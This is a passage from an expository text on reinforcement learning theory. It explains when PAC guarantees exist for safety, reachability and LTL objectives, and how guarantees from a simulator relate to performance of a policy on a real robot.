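Such a rare slip may be harmless in practice. If η is 5 in 100,000, a robot that works for 1,000 steps on the wrong landing has about a 5% chance of falling. The loss is total only because the goal covers an infinite future.

### Reachability and average reward

Alur and colleagues remark that their proof can be adapted to reachability. Yang and colleagues, who worked on the problem at the same time, give a simple example, restated here with a robot. Suppose the robot stands in front of two unlabeled buttons. Most presses do nothing, but with probability p, one button opens the door to the dock and the other opens a trapdoor to a cellar with no exit. In a second MDP, the buttons are swapped.

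The robot will eventually go through either the door or the trapdoor, and whichever button it has just pressed is the right one in exactly one of the two MDPs. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching the dock in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1. If the learner has seen neither opening, it can only guess. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples N that a learner needs before it can output an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ, for ε below 1/2:

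N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1−p).

For 90% confidence, the bound is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. It grows without limit as p tends to 0. The bound holds even with a generative model, because being able to sample any state doesn't make a rare event more frequent.

The example depends on the robot being unable to leave the cellar. If it could get from every state to every other, choosing actions at random would eventually take it to the dock with probability 1. Safety goals are hard even without a trap, because a fall violates the goal even if the robot is carried back up afterward.

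The impossibility result for limit-average reward follows from the one for safety. Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 at every step until the system first enters a bad state, and 0 from then on. The limit-average reward of a run is then 1 if it never enters a bad state and 0 if it does, however late. Its expected value is therefore the probability of never entering a bad state, so a PAC-MDP algorithm for limit-average reward would also be one for safety. The average-reward bounds for generative models don't contradict this, because they depend on the diameter or the bias span of the unknown MDP.

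### Which LTL goals can be learned?

The theorem about safety applies to the whole class, so some individual LTL goals could still be easier. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it meets the goal.

| Goal | LTL formula | When is the outcome certain? | PAC guarantee |
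|---|---|---|---|
| Be upright now and in the next step | up ∧ X up | After two states | Possible |
| Reach the dock within 100 steps | A long formula built with X | After 100 steps at most | Possible |
| Always stay upright | G up | Failure after a fall, success never | Impossible |
| Eventually reach the dock | F dock | Success on arrival, failure possibly never | Impossible |
| Swing up and stay up | F G up | Never | Impossible |
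| Keep returning to the dock | G F dock | Never | Impossible |

For finitary goals, the proof constructs an algorithm in which a finite automaton reads the states as they occur and tracks how much of the goal remains. The learner treats the environment state and the automaton state as one combined state, and gets a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. This turns the goal into ordinary reward over H steps, for which ORLC already has a PAC guarantee. The learner may need many samples, because the number of automaton states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

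For every other formula, Yang and colleagues construct a pair of MDPs like the one with the two buttons. They show that each non-finitary formula has a loop that can be repeated any number of times without settling whether the goal is met. Either repeating the loop forever meets the goal but leaving it the wrong way would violate the goal, or repeating it forever misses the goal but leaving it the right way could still meet the goal. For "always stay upright", the loop is standing, and a fall violates the goal. For "eventually reach the dock", the loop is waiting somewhere else, and going to the dock meets the goal.

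The construction places this loop where the robot presses the buttons. It labels the states behind the two exits so that a run meets the formula exactly when it takes one particular exit. Learning to satisfy the formula is therefore as hard as learning which button opens the door, so the same lower bound applies.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms for LTL goals. In their two-action example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, they estimated how often each combination produced a policy within 0.1 of the optimum after up to 100,000 samples. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to succeed nine times in ten. The pattern was the same in a grid world where the agent sometimes failed to move.

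### Goals that give a score

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a condition that covers both finitary goals, which a run either meets or misses, and discounted reward, which gives each run a score. An objective is a rule that assigns a score to every infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

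Discounted reward meets this condition. For rewards between 0 and 1, two runs that agree on their first H steps differ by at most γ^H/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, agreement on the first 44 steps keeps the difference below ε = 0.1. "Never fall" doesn't meet the condition, because a run that is safe for H steps can still score 0 or 1, however large H is. A goal that scores only 0 or 1 is uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary.

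The theorem says that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee on the number of samples. If the objective is also computable, meaning that a program can calculate a run's score to any desired accuracy, the learner can also work out H and needs only a bounded amount of computation. (Every computable objective is automatically uniformly continuous.)

To prove this, Yang and colleagues cut each run off after H steps, append an arbitrary continuation, and give the score of the completed run as a single reward at step H. This reward may depend on the whole history, so they treat each possible history as a separate state and again apply ORLC.

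The proof shows that a bound exists, but the bound may be enormous. In a corridor with four states and two actions, there are 8⁴⁴, or about 5 × 10³⁹, sequences of 44 state-action pairs. Practical algorithms need to exploit the structure of the objective. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct a PAC-learnable objective that does not meet it, though they know of no such objective already in use.

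One application is to reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards according to what has happened so far. For example, a reward machine can reward the robot for reaching an office only if it has collected a parcel first. With discounting, late rewards hardly affect the score, so a program can calculate the score to any accuracy from a finite part of the run. The objective is therefore computable and has a PAC guarantee.

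### When waiting costs nothing

In a stochastic shortest path problem, the learner tries to reach a goal state at the lowest expected total cost. Each step has a known cost between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. If every step has a positive cost, a policy's expected total cost limits how many steps it takes on average. For example, if each step costs at least 0.01, a policy with an expected total cost of 10 takes at most 1,000 steps on average. If some steps cost zero, the expected total cost no longer limits the number of steps.

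Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues proved the first PAC bounds for this problem in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026, first published in 2021). In their analysis, the minimum cost of a step, c_min, plays part of the role of the discount factor. The discounted simulation lemma multiplies an error in the model by about 1/(1−γ)², while their shortest-path version multiplies it by about V²/c_min, where V is the policy's largest expected cost from any state. A smaller c_min therefore requires a more accurate model, and the lemma no longer applies when c_min is zero. They left open whether learning to ordinary ε-optimality was still possible in that case.

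Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, answered the question. When every step has a positive cost, they show that the number of samples needed in the worst case is of order

S·A·B³/(c_min·ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, where B is the largest expected cost of the optimal policy from any state. Since B depends on the unknown transition probabilities, a user can't calculate this number beforehand. The algorithm instead doubles its guess for B until the data support it. When c_min is 0, there are problems for which no finite number of samples is enough.

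Their example for c_min = 0 also relies on an event too rare to see. A robot can pay 0.5 to be carried to the dock, or wait in front of a door for free. The learner has sampled waiting n times without seeing the door open. The door may never open. It may also open with probability 1/n per step and lead straight to the dock, in which case waiting costs nothing in total and paying wastes 0.5. Or it may open equally rarely onto a detour that costs 1, in which case waiting costs 0.5 more than paying. In either of the last two cases, the learner has about a 37% chance of seeing no opening in n samples, and a rarer opening would bring this probability as close to 100% as one likes. Whichever action the learner chooses, it would therefore cost 0.5 more than the better action in one of these two cases.

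Low regret is still possible when steps carry no penalty, because a learner acting in the environment can switch policies during an episode. It can wait for a while and then accept a penalty. A PAC learner, however, has to commit to one policy after a finite number of samples.

The learner can also use prior knowledge. If it knows that the optimal policy reaches the goal within T steps on average, on the order of T·S·A·B²/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, even if some steps are free. In the example, a learner that knows T is at most 1,000 can rule out that the best plan is to wait for a door that opens once in a million steps.

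### Why discounting does not help

Reaching the dock can be turned into a learnable problem by giving the robot a discounted reward of 1 on arrival, but the best policy for that problem may not be the one most likely to reach the dock. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a run that first reaches the dock at step k earns γ^k instead of 1. The learner therefore maximizes a mixture of how likely and how soon the robot is to arrive.

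For example, a robot can roll down the stairs, which takes it to the dock in one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks it. Or it can wait for a lift, which arrives with probability p at each step and always takes it to the dock. For the reachability goal, waiting has value 1 and the stairs have value 0.6, however small p is. With discounting, the stairs are worth 0.6γ, while waiting is worth

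γp / (1 − γ(1−p)).

For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, this is 0.09, so the policy that maximizes discounted reward is to take the stairs, which breaks the robot 40% of the time. A PAC algorithm for discounted reward would find this policy reliably.

With γ = 0.99, the stairs look better whenever the lift comes less often than about once in 68 steps. Raising γ to 0.9999 only changes that threshold to about once in 6,700 steps. To choose a large enough γ, the user would have to know how rare the lift is.

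Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of discounted rewards solves this. Their counterexample is a structure with four states. For every discounted reward function on it, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that maximizes discounted reward doesn't maximize the probability of reaching the target. They also consider methods that change the MDP itself, for example by adding states. If each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the old one, no such method can turn every safety problem into a discounted one while preserving near-optimality.

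A 2020 method by Bozkurt and colleagues replaces an LTL goal with discounted reward, using two discount factors. Yang and colleagues prove that for any fixed pair of factors, the new objective is computable and therefore has a PAC guarantee. Its optimal policies are also optimal for the LTL goal if the factors are close enough to 1, but how close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The guarantee for any factors chosen in advance therefore covers the discounted objective, not the LTL goal.

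## What can still be learned when no PAC guarantee exists?

A robot that has waited 3,000 steps for a lift without seeing it can't tell whether the lift is rare or doesn't exist. If it knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand, it can be fairly sure that the lift doesn't exist, because a real lift would have less than a 5% chance of not appearing in that time. The impossibility proofs rely on events that can be arbitrarily rare, so knowing a minimum probability for those events can restore a PAC guarantee. Without such knowledge, a learner can still converge in the limit.

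### The smallest probability

Let p_min be the smallest nonzero transition probability. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, assume that the learner knows a lower bound on it. If an action had an outcome that the learner has not yet seen, n tries would all miss it with probability at most (1−p_min)ⁿ. This is at most δ once

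n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p_min).

Six tries are enough when p_min = 1/3 and δ = 0.1, but it takes about 3 million when p_min = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05. Ashok and colleagues consider the assumption fairly mild because chemists, for example, typically know bounds on reaction rates.

Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability of reaching the target, initially 0 and 1. It subtracts a margin, given by Hoeffding's inequality, from the frequency of each observed transition. The probability left over counts as certain failure in the lower bound and as certain success in the upper bound. In one example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability, but four of the first five tries reach the dead end. The margin for five tries is 0.48, so the learner assigns the dead end a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.68.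 After 500 tries the margin is below 0.05, and the interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

Loops need special treatment. If a robot can walk back and forth between two rooms forever, an upper bound of 1 for each room keeps the other's bound at 1, and updates never lower either bound. Such a set of states is called an end component. The algorithm lowers the upper bounds in an end component to the value of its best exit, or to 0 if it has none. This would be a mistake if the algorithm had overlooked an exit, so it first tries each action n times if the action seems to stay inside the component, with n from the formula above.

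A user can stop Ashok and colleagues' algorithm at any time and get an interval that contains the optimal value with probability at least 1−δ, provided that the stated bound on p_min is correct. They also prove that some schedule of simulations makes the interval as narrow as the user wants, but they call the number of simulations infeasibly large. They ran the algorithm on 16 models, including some two-player games, for up to 30 minutes each. The interval was narrower than 0.1 on six models and had not narrowed at all on five. When they also gave the algorithm the number of possible next states for each action, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16.

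### How long does a run have to be?

A bound on p_min limits how long the learner may have to wait for one event, but reaching a goal can take many rare events in a row. Other PAC results therefore assume a more direct measure of how long runs need to be.

For reaching a target, one such measure is the expected conditional distance, which in an MDP is the average number of steps the fastest optimal policy needs to reach the target, counting only the runs that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this measure to two-player games. If the distance is at most L, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction ε of the successful runs take longer than L/ε steps. Stopping every run after L/ε steps therefore lowers the probability of success by at most ε. This turns "eventually reach the dock" into "reach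 the dock within L/ε steps", which has a PAC guarantee.

For a lift that comes once in a thousand steps, L is 1,000. To guarantee ε = 0.1, Asadi and colleagues would use a horizon of 2(L+1)/ε, or 20,020 steps. Their sample bound is polynomial but contains L⁷ and 1/ε¹⁰. They also note that p_min bounds L by (1/p_min)^|S|, which is 10 billion for ten states and a p_min of 0.1.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) covers all LTL goals. Under a fixed memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting all of them. Whether the run meets a goal such as "keep returning to the dock" depends on that set. The ε-recurrence time of a policy is the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set at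 least twice, with probability at least 1−ε. The ε-recurrence time T of an MDP is the largest such number over all deterministic memoryless policies. After T steps, the learner has usually seen all the states that the run will keep visiting.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, resembles R-MAX. It treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times as a sure way to meet the goal, follows the best policy in this optimistic model for T steps at a time, and stops when that policy no longer leads to insufficiently tried actions. The number of policies that are not 9ε-optimal is at most of order

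|S|³|A|T³/ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1−2δ. If the goal needs an automaton, |S| counts combined states of the environment and the automaton.

In a small grid world with 12 combined states and 4 actions, the goal was to visit two cells repeatedly without falling into a trap. T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k gives about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and the run took about 40 minutes. All the resulting policies Perez and colleagues observed were optimal, although the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 6ε, or 0.3. A user who knew only p_min, which is 0.2 here, could still calculate a finite upper limit on T from another of their formulas, but that limit is about 22 billion steps, which is too large to be useful even for this grid.

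### What does knowing the possible transitions add?

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an algorithm whose proof requires the learned model to have exactly the same possible transitions as the environment. The learner in the later *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* doesn't need to know which transitions are possible. To meet an LTL goal, a run has to reach a part of the environment where it can then meet the goal with probability 1, and which parts qualify depends only on the MDP's graph, meaning its possible transitions. Once the learner knows these parts, it only has to estimate how likely it is to reach them.

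But the graph alone doesn't give a PAC bound. Suppose a lift comes rarely and takes the robot either to the dock or to a cellar with no exit. In one building nine lifts in ten go to the dock, and in another only one in ten does. The robot can also take stairs that lead to the dock with probability 0.6. Both buildings have the same graph, but the lift is the better choice only in the first. The robot can't tell the buildings apart until a lift has come, and no number of samples fixed in advance guarantees that one will.

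Fu and Topcu therefore also give the learner a time horizon T. By time T, the optimal policy's probability of having reached a suitable part of the environment is within ε of its final value. The number of steps is then polynomial in T and the size of the MDP. In an example with eight states, T = 15, an error tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the algorithm stopped after 274,968 steps. Its policy had become optimal at step 204,468.

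Even without T, a robot that knows the graph can tell when it has enough data. If it knows that the lift can come and where the lift can go, it can keep waiting until it has seen enough lifts to estimate how often they go to the dock, though it can't say beforehand how long this will take. A robot that doesn't know whether there is a lift can't tell when it has enough data.

### From temporal goals to average reward

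Alur and colleagues left open whether a learner with no extra knowledge could at least converge in the limit for LTL goals. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that it can, by translating each goal into a problem of maximizing average reward.

Rewards that depend only on the current transition are not enough for this translation. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. One policy visits it once and then drives around elsewhere forever, and another drives around elsewhere from the start. Both earn the same average reward, whatever the rewards are, because a single visit doesn't affect a long-run average, but only the first policy meets the goal.

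A reward machine solves this problem because it has memory. It tracks whether the car has visited the station zero times, once, or more than once, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. The first policy then has an average reward of 1 and the second has 0.

For a general LTL goal, the reward machine tracks the run with an automaton and gives a reward of 1 per step while the run stays in an end component in which it can meet the goal. A large end component may contain loops that don't meet the goal. For instance, if the goal is to visit a room repeatedly, the robot could stand in the corridor outside and collect the reward forever. The machine therefore designates a smaller component with one action for each state, and stops giving the reward if the learner takes any other action.

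Because the learner doesn't know the true graph, the machine records every transition seen so far and assigns rewards according to the graph they form. It may reward a loop that has an undiscovered exit, but a run that keeps using the loop will discover the exit with probability 1, and the machine then corrects its rewards. Recording the transitions makes the machine exponentially large, but it ensures that a policy that is ε-optimal for average reward is also ε-optimal for the LTL goal.

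Average reward has no PAC guarantee either, so the learner applies the staged construction to a series of discounted problems, with discount factor 1−1/k and accuracy 1/k in stage k. If a policy's average reward is below the best by g, its discounted value in stage k is below the best by gk, up to a bounded amount. This loss exceeds the accuracy 1/k once k is large enough. Since there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, every successful stage from some point on rules out all those whose average reward is below the best.

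For the robot that can take the stairs or wait for a lift that always goes to the dock, the translation amounts to a reward of 1 for every step after the robot reaches the dock. If the lift comes once in a thousand steps, taking the stairs is optimal in the discounted problems until about stage 1,500. With a generative model, the number of samples per state-action pair in stage k grows like k⁵, ignoring logarithms, and 1,500⁵ is about 8 × 10¹⁵. The paper reports no experiments.

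### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues avoid rewards and discounting. They consider only reachability, but other LTL goals reduce to reaching a suitable part of the environment. Their algorithm repeatedly uses the method for a known p_min, each time with a smaller guess. Stage k works as follows:

1. The learner sets its guess for p_min, its accuracy and its failure probability all to 2^−k.
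2. It runs N_k simulations. In each step it takes a random action with a fixed probability, and otherwise an action that looked best in the previous stage. A simulation ends at the target or when the learner concludes, on the basis of its guess, that it is stuck in a loop.
3. It builds a partial model from the transitions it has counted, and merges each end component into a single state.
4. It computes lower and upper bounds on the values, starting again from 0 and 1 so that errors from earlier stages don't carry over.
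5. It outputs a policy that chooses the action with the highest upper bound in each state. Within an end component, the policy heads for the best exit.

While the guess is too large, the learner may mistake a rare exit for no exit. If it tested a loop with the guess and the failure probability both set to 1/32, it would conclude after 110 waits without a lift that none was coming. But a lift that comes on average once in a thousand steps has about a 90% chance of not coming in that time.

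Once the guess 2^−k is a valid lower bound on p_min, enough simulations make the stage's policy 2^−k-optimal with probability at least 1−2^−k. The learner does not detect when this happens. When 2^−k also falls below the gap in value between the best policies and the next best, a 2^−k-optimal policy must be exactly optimal. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, so all policies from some stage on are optimal.

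In the example with the stairs and the lift, the gap is 0.4, so an accuracy of 2^−2 is enough. The guess first becomes small enough in stage 10 if the lift comes once in a thousand steps, and in stage 20 if it comes once in a million.

The earlier theorem for average reward guarantees that, with probability 1, all policies from some stage on are exactly optimal, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result as convergence in value only. Their own analysis adds a description of that stage in terms of p_min and the gap.

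### How small can the gap be?

The gap is positive because there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. But it can be tiny even if no transition is rare. If two doors lead to the dock with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5000001, the gap is one ten-millionth, although p_min is almost one half.

Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap for MDPs with rational transition probabilities in which every policy eventually reaches a final state. For each state-action pair, take the smallest common denominator of its transition probabilities, and let D be the largest of these. The values of a policy solve a system of linear equations, and multiplying each equation by its common denominator makes all the coefficients whole numbers. By Cramer's rule, every value is then a fraction whose denominator is at most

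Q = (2D)^(|A||S|) · 2^|S|.

Two different fractions with denominators of at most Q differ by at least 1/Q², so the gap is at least 1/Q².

For four states, two actions and D = 10, this is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, so the accuracy is guaranteed to be fine enough only from stage 78 on. The bound is a worst case, and the gap in the lift example is far larger. But a user who knew an upper bound on D could calculate such a stage, because p_min is at least 1/D.

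The number of simulations per stage is a bigger obstacle. In the worst case covered by the proof, the learner can reach some transition only by choosing the right action at random and getting the rarest outcome |S| times in a row. With ten states, two actions, a random action half of the time and a guess of 2^−10 for the probability of the rarest outcome, the chance of this in one simulation is only guaranteed to be at least 2^−120. The learner may therefore need about 10³⁶ simulations to see the transition once, and the proof requires it to see every transition many times.

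### Nine benchmarks

For their experiments, Palasamudram and colleagues replaced this "astronomically large" number with one that grows only with k² and the number of states discovered. They also took extra samples where the test for end components needed them and used a shortcut to detect loops. They therefore tested a practical variant rather than the schedule in the theorem.

They ran it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, which ranged from 7 to 27,766 states. The policies settled at a median of stage 2 and an average of stage 2.3. The slowest benchmark, based on the game Pac-Man, took seven stages. The number of samples varied much more, from 55 on the smallest model to 569 million on a model of a network protocol with 1,038 states. On the largest model, the learner needed about 454,000 samples and visited only 3.9% of the states.

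The bounds on the values took much longer to converge than the policy. On a benchmark in which philosophers share forks at a table, the policy was stable from stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. A policy can be optimal long before the learner can show that it is, because the policy only has to rank the actions correctly.

Some of the benchmarks were not very demanding. In one, no policy can reach the target, so every policy is optimal. In six others, an optimal policy reaches the target with probability 1. In the remaining two, the learned policies reached the target with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.54, compared with optimal values of 0.50 and 0.55.

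### Why the learner can't tell when it is done

The researchers knew the benchmarks' optimal values, so they could recognize when the policies had settled at the optimum. A learner in an unknown environment doesn't have these values to check its policy against. The implementation stops when a stage narrows the bounds too little, but no theorem guarantees that the policy is optimal by then.

A better stopping rule would not solve this. In the two-button example, a rule that always stops eventually must also stop when neither button does anything, and in that case it almost always stops within some number n of presses. If the working button opens the door rarely enough, the door will usually stay shut for all n presses, so the rule will usually stop before the robot has learned which button works.

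After stage k, the guarantee is therefore only conditional. If the learner has run the number of simulations the proof requires, and if no possible transition has a probability below 2^−k, then its policy is 2^−k-optimal with probability at least 1−2^−k. The user has to know from another source, such as the simulator's code, whether the second condition holds.

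## What do the guarantees tell someone who trains a policy in a simulator?

The asymptotic and PAC guarantees both concern the MDP that produced the samples, which here is the simulator, so neither ensures that a delivery robot trained there will work in a real building. They can still help an engineer decide when to stop training, and the theory behind them gives an estimate of how much worse the policy may perform outside the simulator.

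### When may training stop?

An asymptotic guarantee gives no rule for when to stop training. Chen and colleagues add that asymptotic analysis offers limited guidance on data efficiency in large applications, because it holds the problem size fixed while the number of samples grows. Engineers often stop when the learning curve goes flat, but this can happen before the learner finds a better policy. If a robot takes the stairs and reaches its dock in 60% of runs, the curve can stay flat at 60% for weeks before the learner discovers a rare lift that always goes there.

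A PAC guarantee gives a sample budget, but usually one much larger than needed. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the plug-in method's guarantee requires 6.4 trillion simulated transitions, even if the simulated problem is easy.

Some algorithms use the data to decide when to stop. *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning* (Khamaru, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that stops the estimation of optimal values early on problems with favorable structure. The risk-sensitive algorithm in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) computes an upper limit on how far its current policy falls short and uses that limit to decide when to stop. Steier recommends using certificates like ORLC's in the same way.

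An engineer can also freeze the policy and test it. As with a lever's payout, 738 fresh runs are enough to estimate its success probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states or the algorithm that produced the policy. If the robot reaches the dock within the time limit in 97% of these runs, its true success probability is at least 92%. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so this one is within 0.08 of the optimum. If it succeeds in only 60% of the runs, the engineer can't tell from the test whether a better policy exists.

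This works even for "eventually reach the dock", a goal without a PAC guarantee, because a run that reaches the dock before the test ends has permanently met the goal. It doesn't work for "never fall", since a robot that is still upright at the end of a test may fall later.

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) applies this approach to neural networks. The researchers train until the algorithm converges or the computing budget runs out, freeze the network, and run it for several more episodes. From these episodes they calculate a bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ, and find that fairly few episodes are enough to make it tight.

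Testing many saved policies and keeping the best takes somewhat more runs per policy than testing just one. For 100 saved policies, 1,659 runs of each keep all the estimates within 0.05 of the true values with 95% confidence.

### Do mistakes during training matter?

In a simulator, mistakes waste only computing time, so the engineer can ignore the policies executed during learning and judge the learner by the policy it outputs. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often fail to say whether they are solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in for a system that will learn while deployed. The best policy found is a sensible measure for solving a simulator, but the reward earned while learning usually matters too if the system will learn in deployment.

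The difference between solving a simulator and learning in deployment is clear when a learner's performance gets worse as training continues. Someone solving a simulator can save the best policy from before the decline and still get a good result, but for a deployed learner the same decline is a failure.

The purpose also determines which algorithms are suitable. PQN, a version of Q-learning for neural networks, can learn from up to 1,024 copies of a simulator at once. Vandergrift and colleagues run it on a small version of the video game *Asterix* with 128 copies and with one, to show that impressive results with many copies can mislead someone who will later have a single physical system. Results that depend on resetting the simulator to chosen states can mislead in the same way, because a deployed robot can't return to an earlier moment.

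If the "simulator" is the real robot, as Alur and colleagues allow, their bound on bad output policies doesn't limit how often the robot falls while it explores. For that, the engineer needs a guarantee about the policies the robot executes, such as Uniform-PAC. In one intermediate case, from Vandergrift and colleagues, an engineer watches over a factory robot while it learns, and only its later performance counts.

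### Does the guarantee carry over to the real system?

Suppose the simulator has the right states, actions and rewards, but for every state and action assigns 0.1% of the transition probability to the wrong next states. The loss in reality then splits into the same terms as for the plug-in method, with the simulator in place of the empirical MDP.

For γ = 0.99, the simulation lemma limits the error in the simulated values of the learner's policy and the policy that is best in reality to 0.99 × 0.001/0.01² = 9.9 each. If the learner's policy is ε-optimal in the simulator, its real value may therefore be up to 19.8 + ε below that of the best policy, where the largest possible value is 100.

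More simulated samples reduce only ε. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 takes about a hundred times as many samples and improves the bound from 20.8 to 19.9.

Losses of nearly this size do occur. Suppose a robot can work in either of two rooms and earns 1 per step until it breaks down. In the simulator, it breaks down with probability 0.001 per step in both rooms, so both are worth 91.0 and the learner may choose either. In reality, it never breaks down in the first room and breaks down with probability 0.002 per step in the second. The first room is worth 100 and the second 83.5, so the wrong choice loses 16.5. With γ = 0.999, the rooms are worth 1,000 and 334, and the wrong choice loses 666.

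*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the original lemma is quite loose, and vacuous for large discount factors, and proves a version that is as tight as possible. One can see some of the slack by imagining a real and a simulated robot following the same policy side by side. With an error of 0.001, they can move to the same next state with probability 0.999 at each step, and their rewards differ only after they separate. For γ = 0.99, this argument lowers the limit on the error in each policy's value from 9.9 to 9.0. For γ = 0.999, the usual bound on the total loss is 1,998, although no policy is worth more than 1,000. The side-by-side argument gives 999.5, which is only just below that maximum.

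*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the loss at 2H² times the simulator's error for runs of fixed length H. With 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the bound is again 20 out of a possible 100.

### Which simulator errors matter?

Simulator errors affect a policy only in the states it visits. *Memphis* (2026), which bounds the effect of simulator errors on an AI agent's test score, concludes that the simulator has to be accurate in the situations the tested agent reaches, which may differ from those another agent reaches. Repeating the evaluation doesn't remove the bias these errors cause, but auditing the simulator can find some of them.

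Favorable errors matter more in training, because training selects whatever behavior earns a high reward in the simulator. In a five-state example from *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), the shortest simulated path to the goal passes through a state from which the real system can't recover. The simulator's optimal policy therefore fails completely in reality.

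A few test runs on the real system would expose this kind of error. They wouldn't expose the opposite error, where the simulator makes a good option look bad, because the policy never tries that option.

An algorithm can also learn where the simulator needs to be accurate. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes an agent that has to pass through a small gap in a wall dividing a plane, in complicated winds. The initial data come from random movement, and the first simulator is inaccurate in the gap. The algorithm then concentrates on that region until the simulator models the wind there accurately.

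### Repairing an imperfect simulator

Real data can correct a simulator, but it can take a lot of data to find even a single error. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, describes a grid world where a wall with one gate separates the agent from its reward. The simulator is wrong about only one state-action pair, showing solid wall where the gate is, but it is useless because the agent still has to try every section of the wall.

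Jiang therefore assumes that the simulator is optimistic, and stays so when any of its errors are corrected. In other words, its optimal value must never fall below the real one. An algorithm can then repair the simulator as follows:

1. It computes the best policy in the current simulator and runs it in reality.
2. If the real return is close enough to the simulated one, it outputs the policy.
3. Otherwise it keeps running the policy and records what happens. Once it has enough observations of some state-action pair, it replaces the simulator's probabilities for that pair with the observed frequencies and returns to step 1.

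The stopping test works because the simulator is optimistic, so a policy that earns as much reward in reality as the simulator predicts must be near-optimal. If the policy earns clearly less, its runs must be passing through state-action pairs where the simulator is wrong, so the algorithm is collecting the data it needs. R-MAX relies on the same argument for unknown pairs.

If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator is wrong at X pairs, the number of real runs is at most of order

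X·(X + log(1/δ))·H⁴/ε³,

up to logarithmic factors. The numbers of states and actions don't appear. But with X = 10, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is still 1.3 billion runs, leaving out constants. A pair also counts as wrong if its probabilities are off by more than ε/(10H²), which is 0.0001 here, so a simulator with an error of 0.001 everywhere would be wrong everywhere. Jiang acknowledges that it can be unrealistic to assume only a few wrong pairs.

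If the engineer can't change the simulator's code, a variant of the algorithm ends every simulated run that enters a state-action pair where it has found the simulator to be wrong. The learner then avoids these pairs, which reduces H⁴ to H² in the bound but may rule out a good route. In either case, the learner has to alternate between the simulator and reality. Jiang proves that no algorithm can achieve a bound polynomial in X, H and 1/ε if it collects all its real data without consulting the simulator.

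### Using a simulator to learn how to explore

Wagenmaker and colleagues use the simulator to learn how to collect useful data in reality. In their combination lock example, the agent has two actions and must choose a particular one many times in a row to reach the state where it can learn which policy is best. The simulator is wrong only about what happens at the end. Its optimal policy chooses the other action, so an agent that follows this policy with some random actions needs exponentially many real episodes to reach that state. A policy trained in the simulator to reach as many states as possible gets there quickly.

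For environments whose transition probabilities depend on d features, they prove that such exploration policies need only a polynomial number of real episodes, of order d²H¹⁶/ε⁸ up to a logarithmic factor. The proof requires a simulator so accurate that a real and a simulated run of the same policy differ with probability at most 1/512. A policy that succeeds in such a simulator would almost always succeed in reality too, so exploration helps only to remove the small remaining loss.

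The idea also worked in an experiment with a much larger mismatch. A robot arm had to push a puck from the center of a surface to its edge. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps, used them to collect data on the real arm, and trained a policy on those data. This policy solved the task in all six runs. Another policy was trained to solve the task in the simulator and then fine-tuned on the real arm. Although the researchers had varied the table's friction during simulated training, that policy failed in all six runs.

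The theorem can't explain this result, because if its condition had held, the directly transferred policy would hardly ever have failed. The experiment is evidence that the method can help on a real robot, but it covers only one task.

### Testing a policy before it acts

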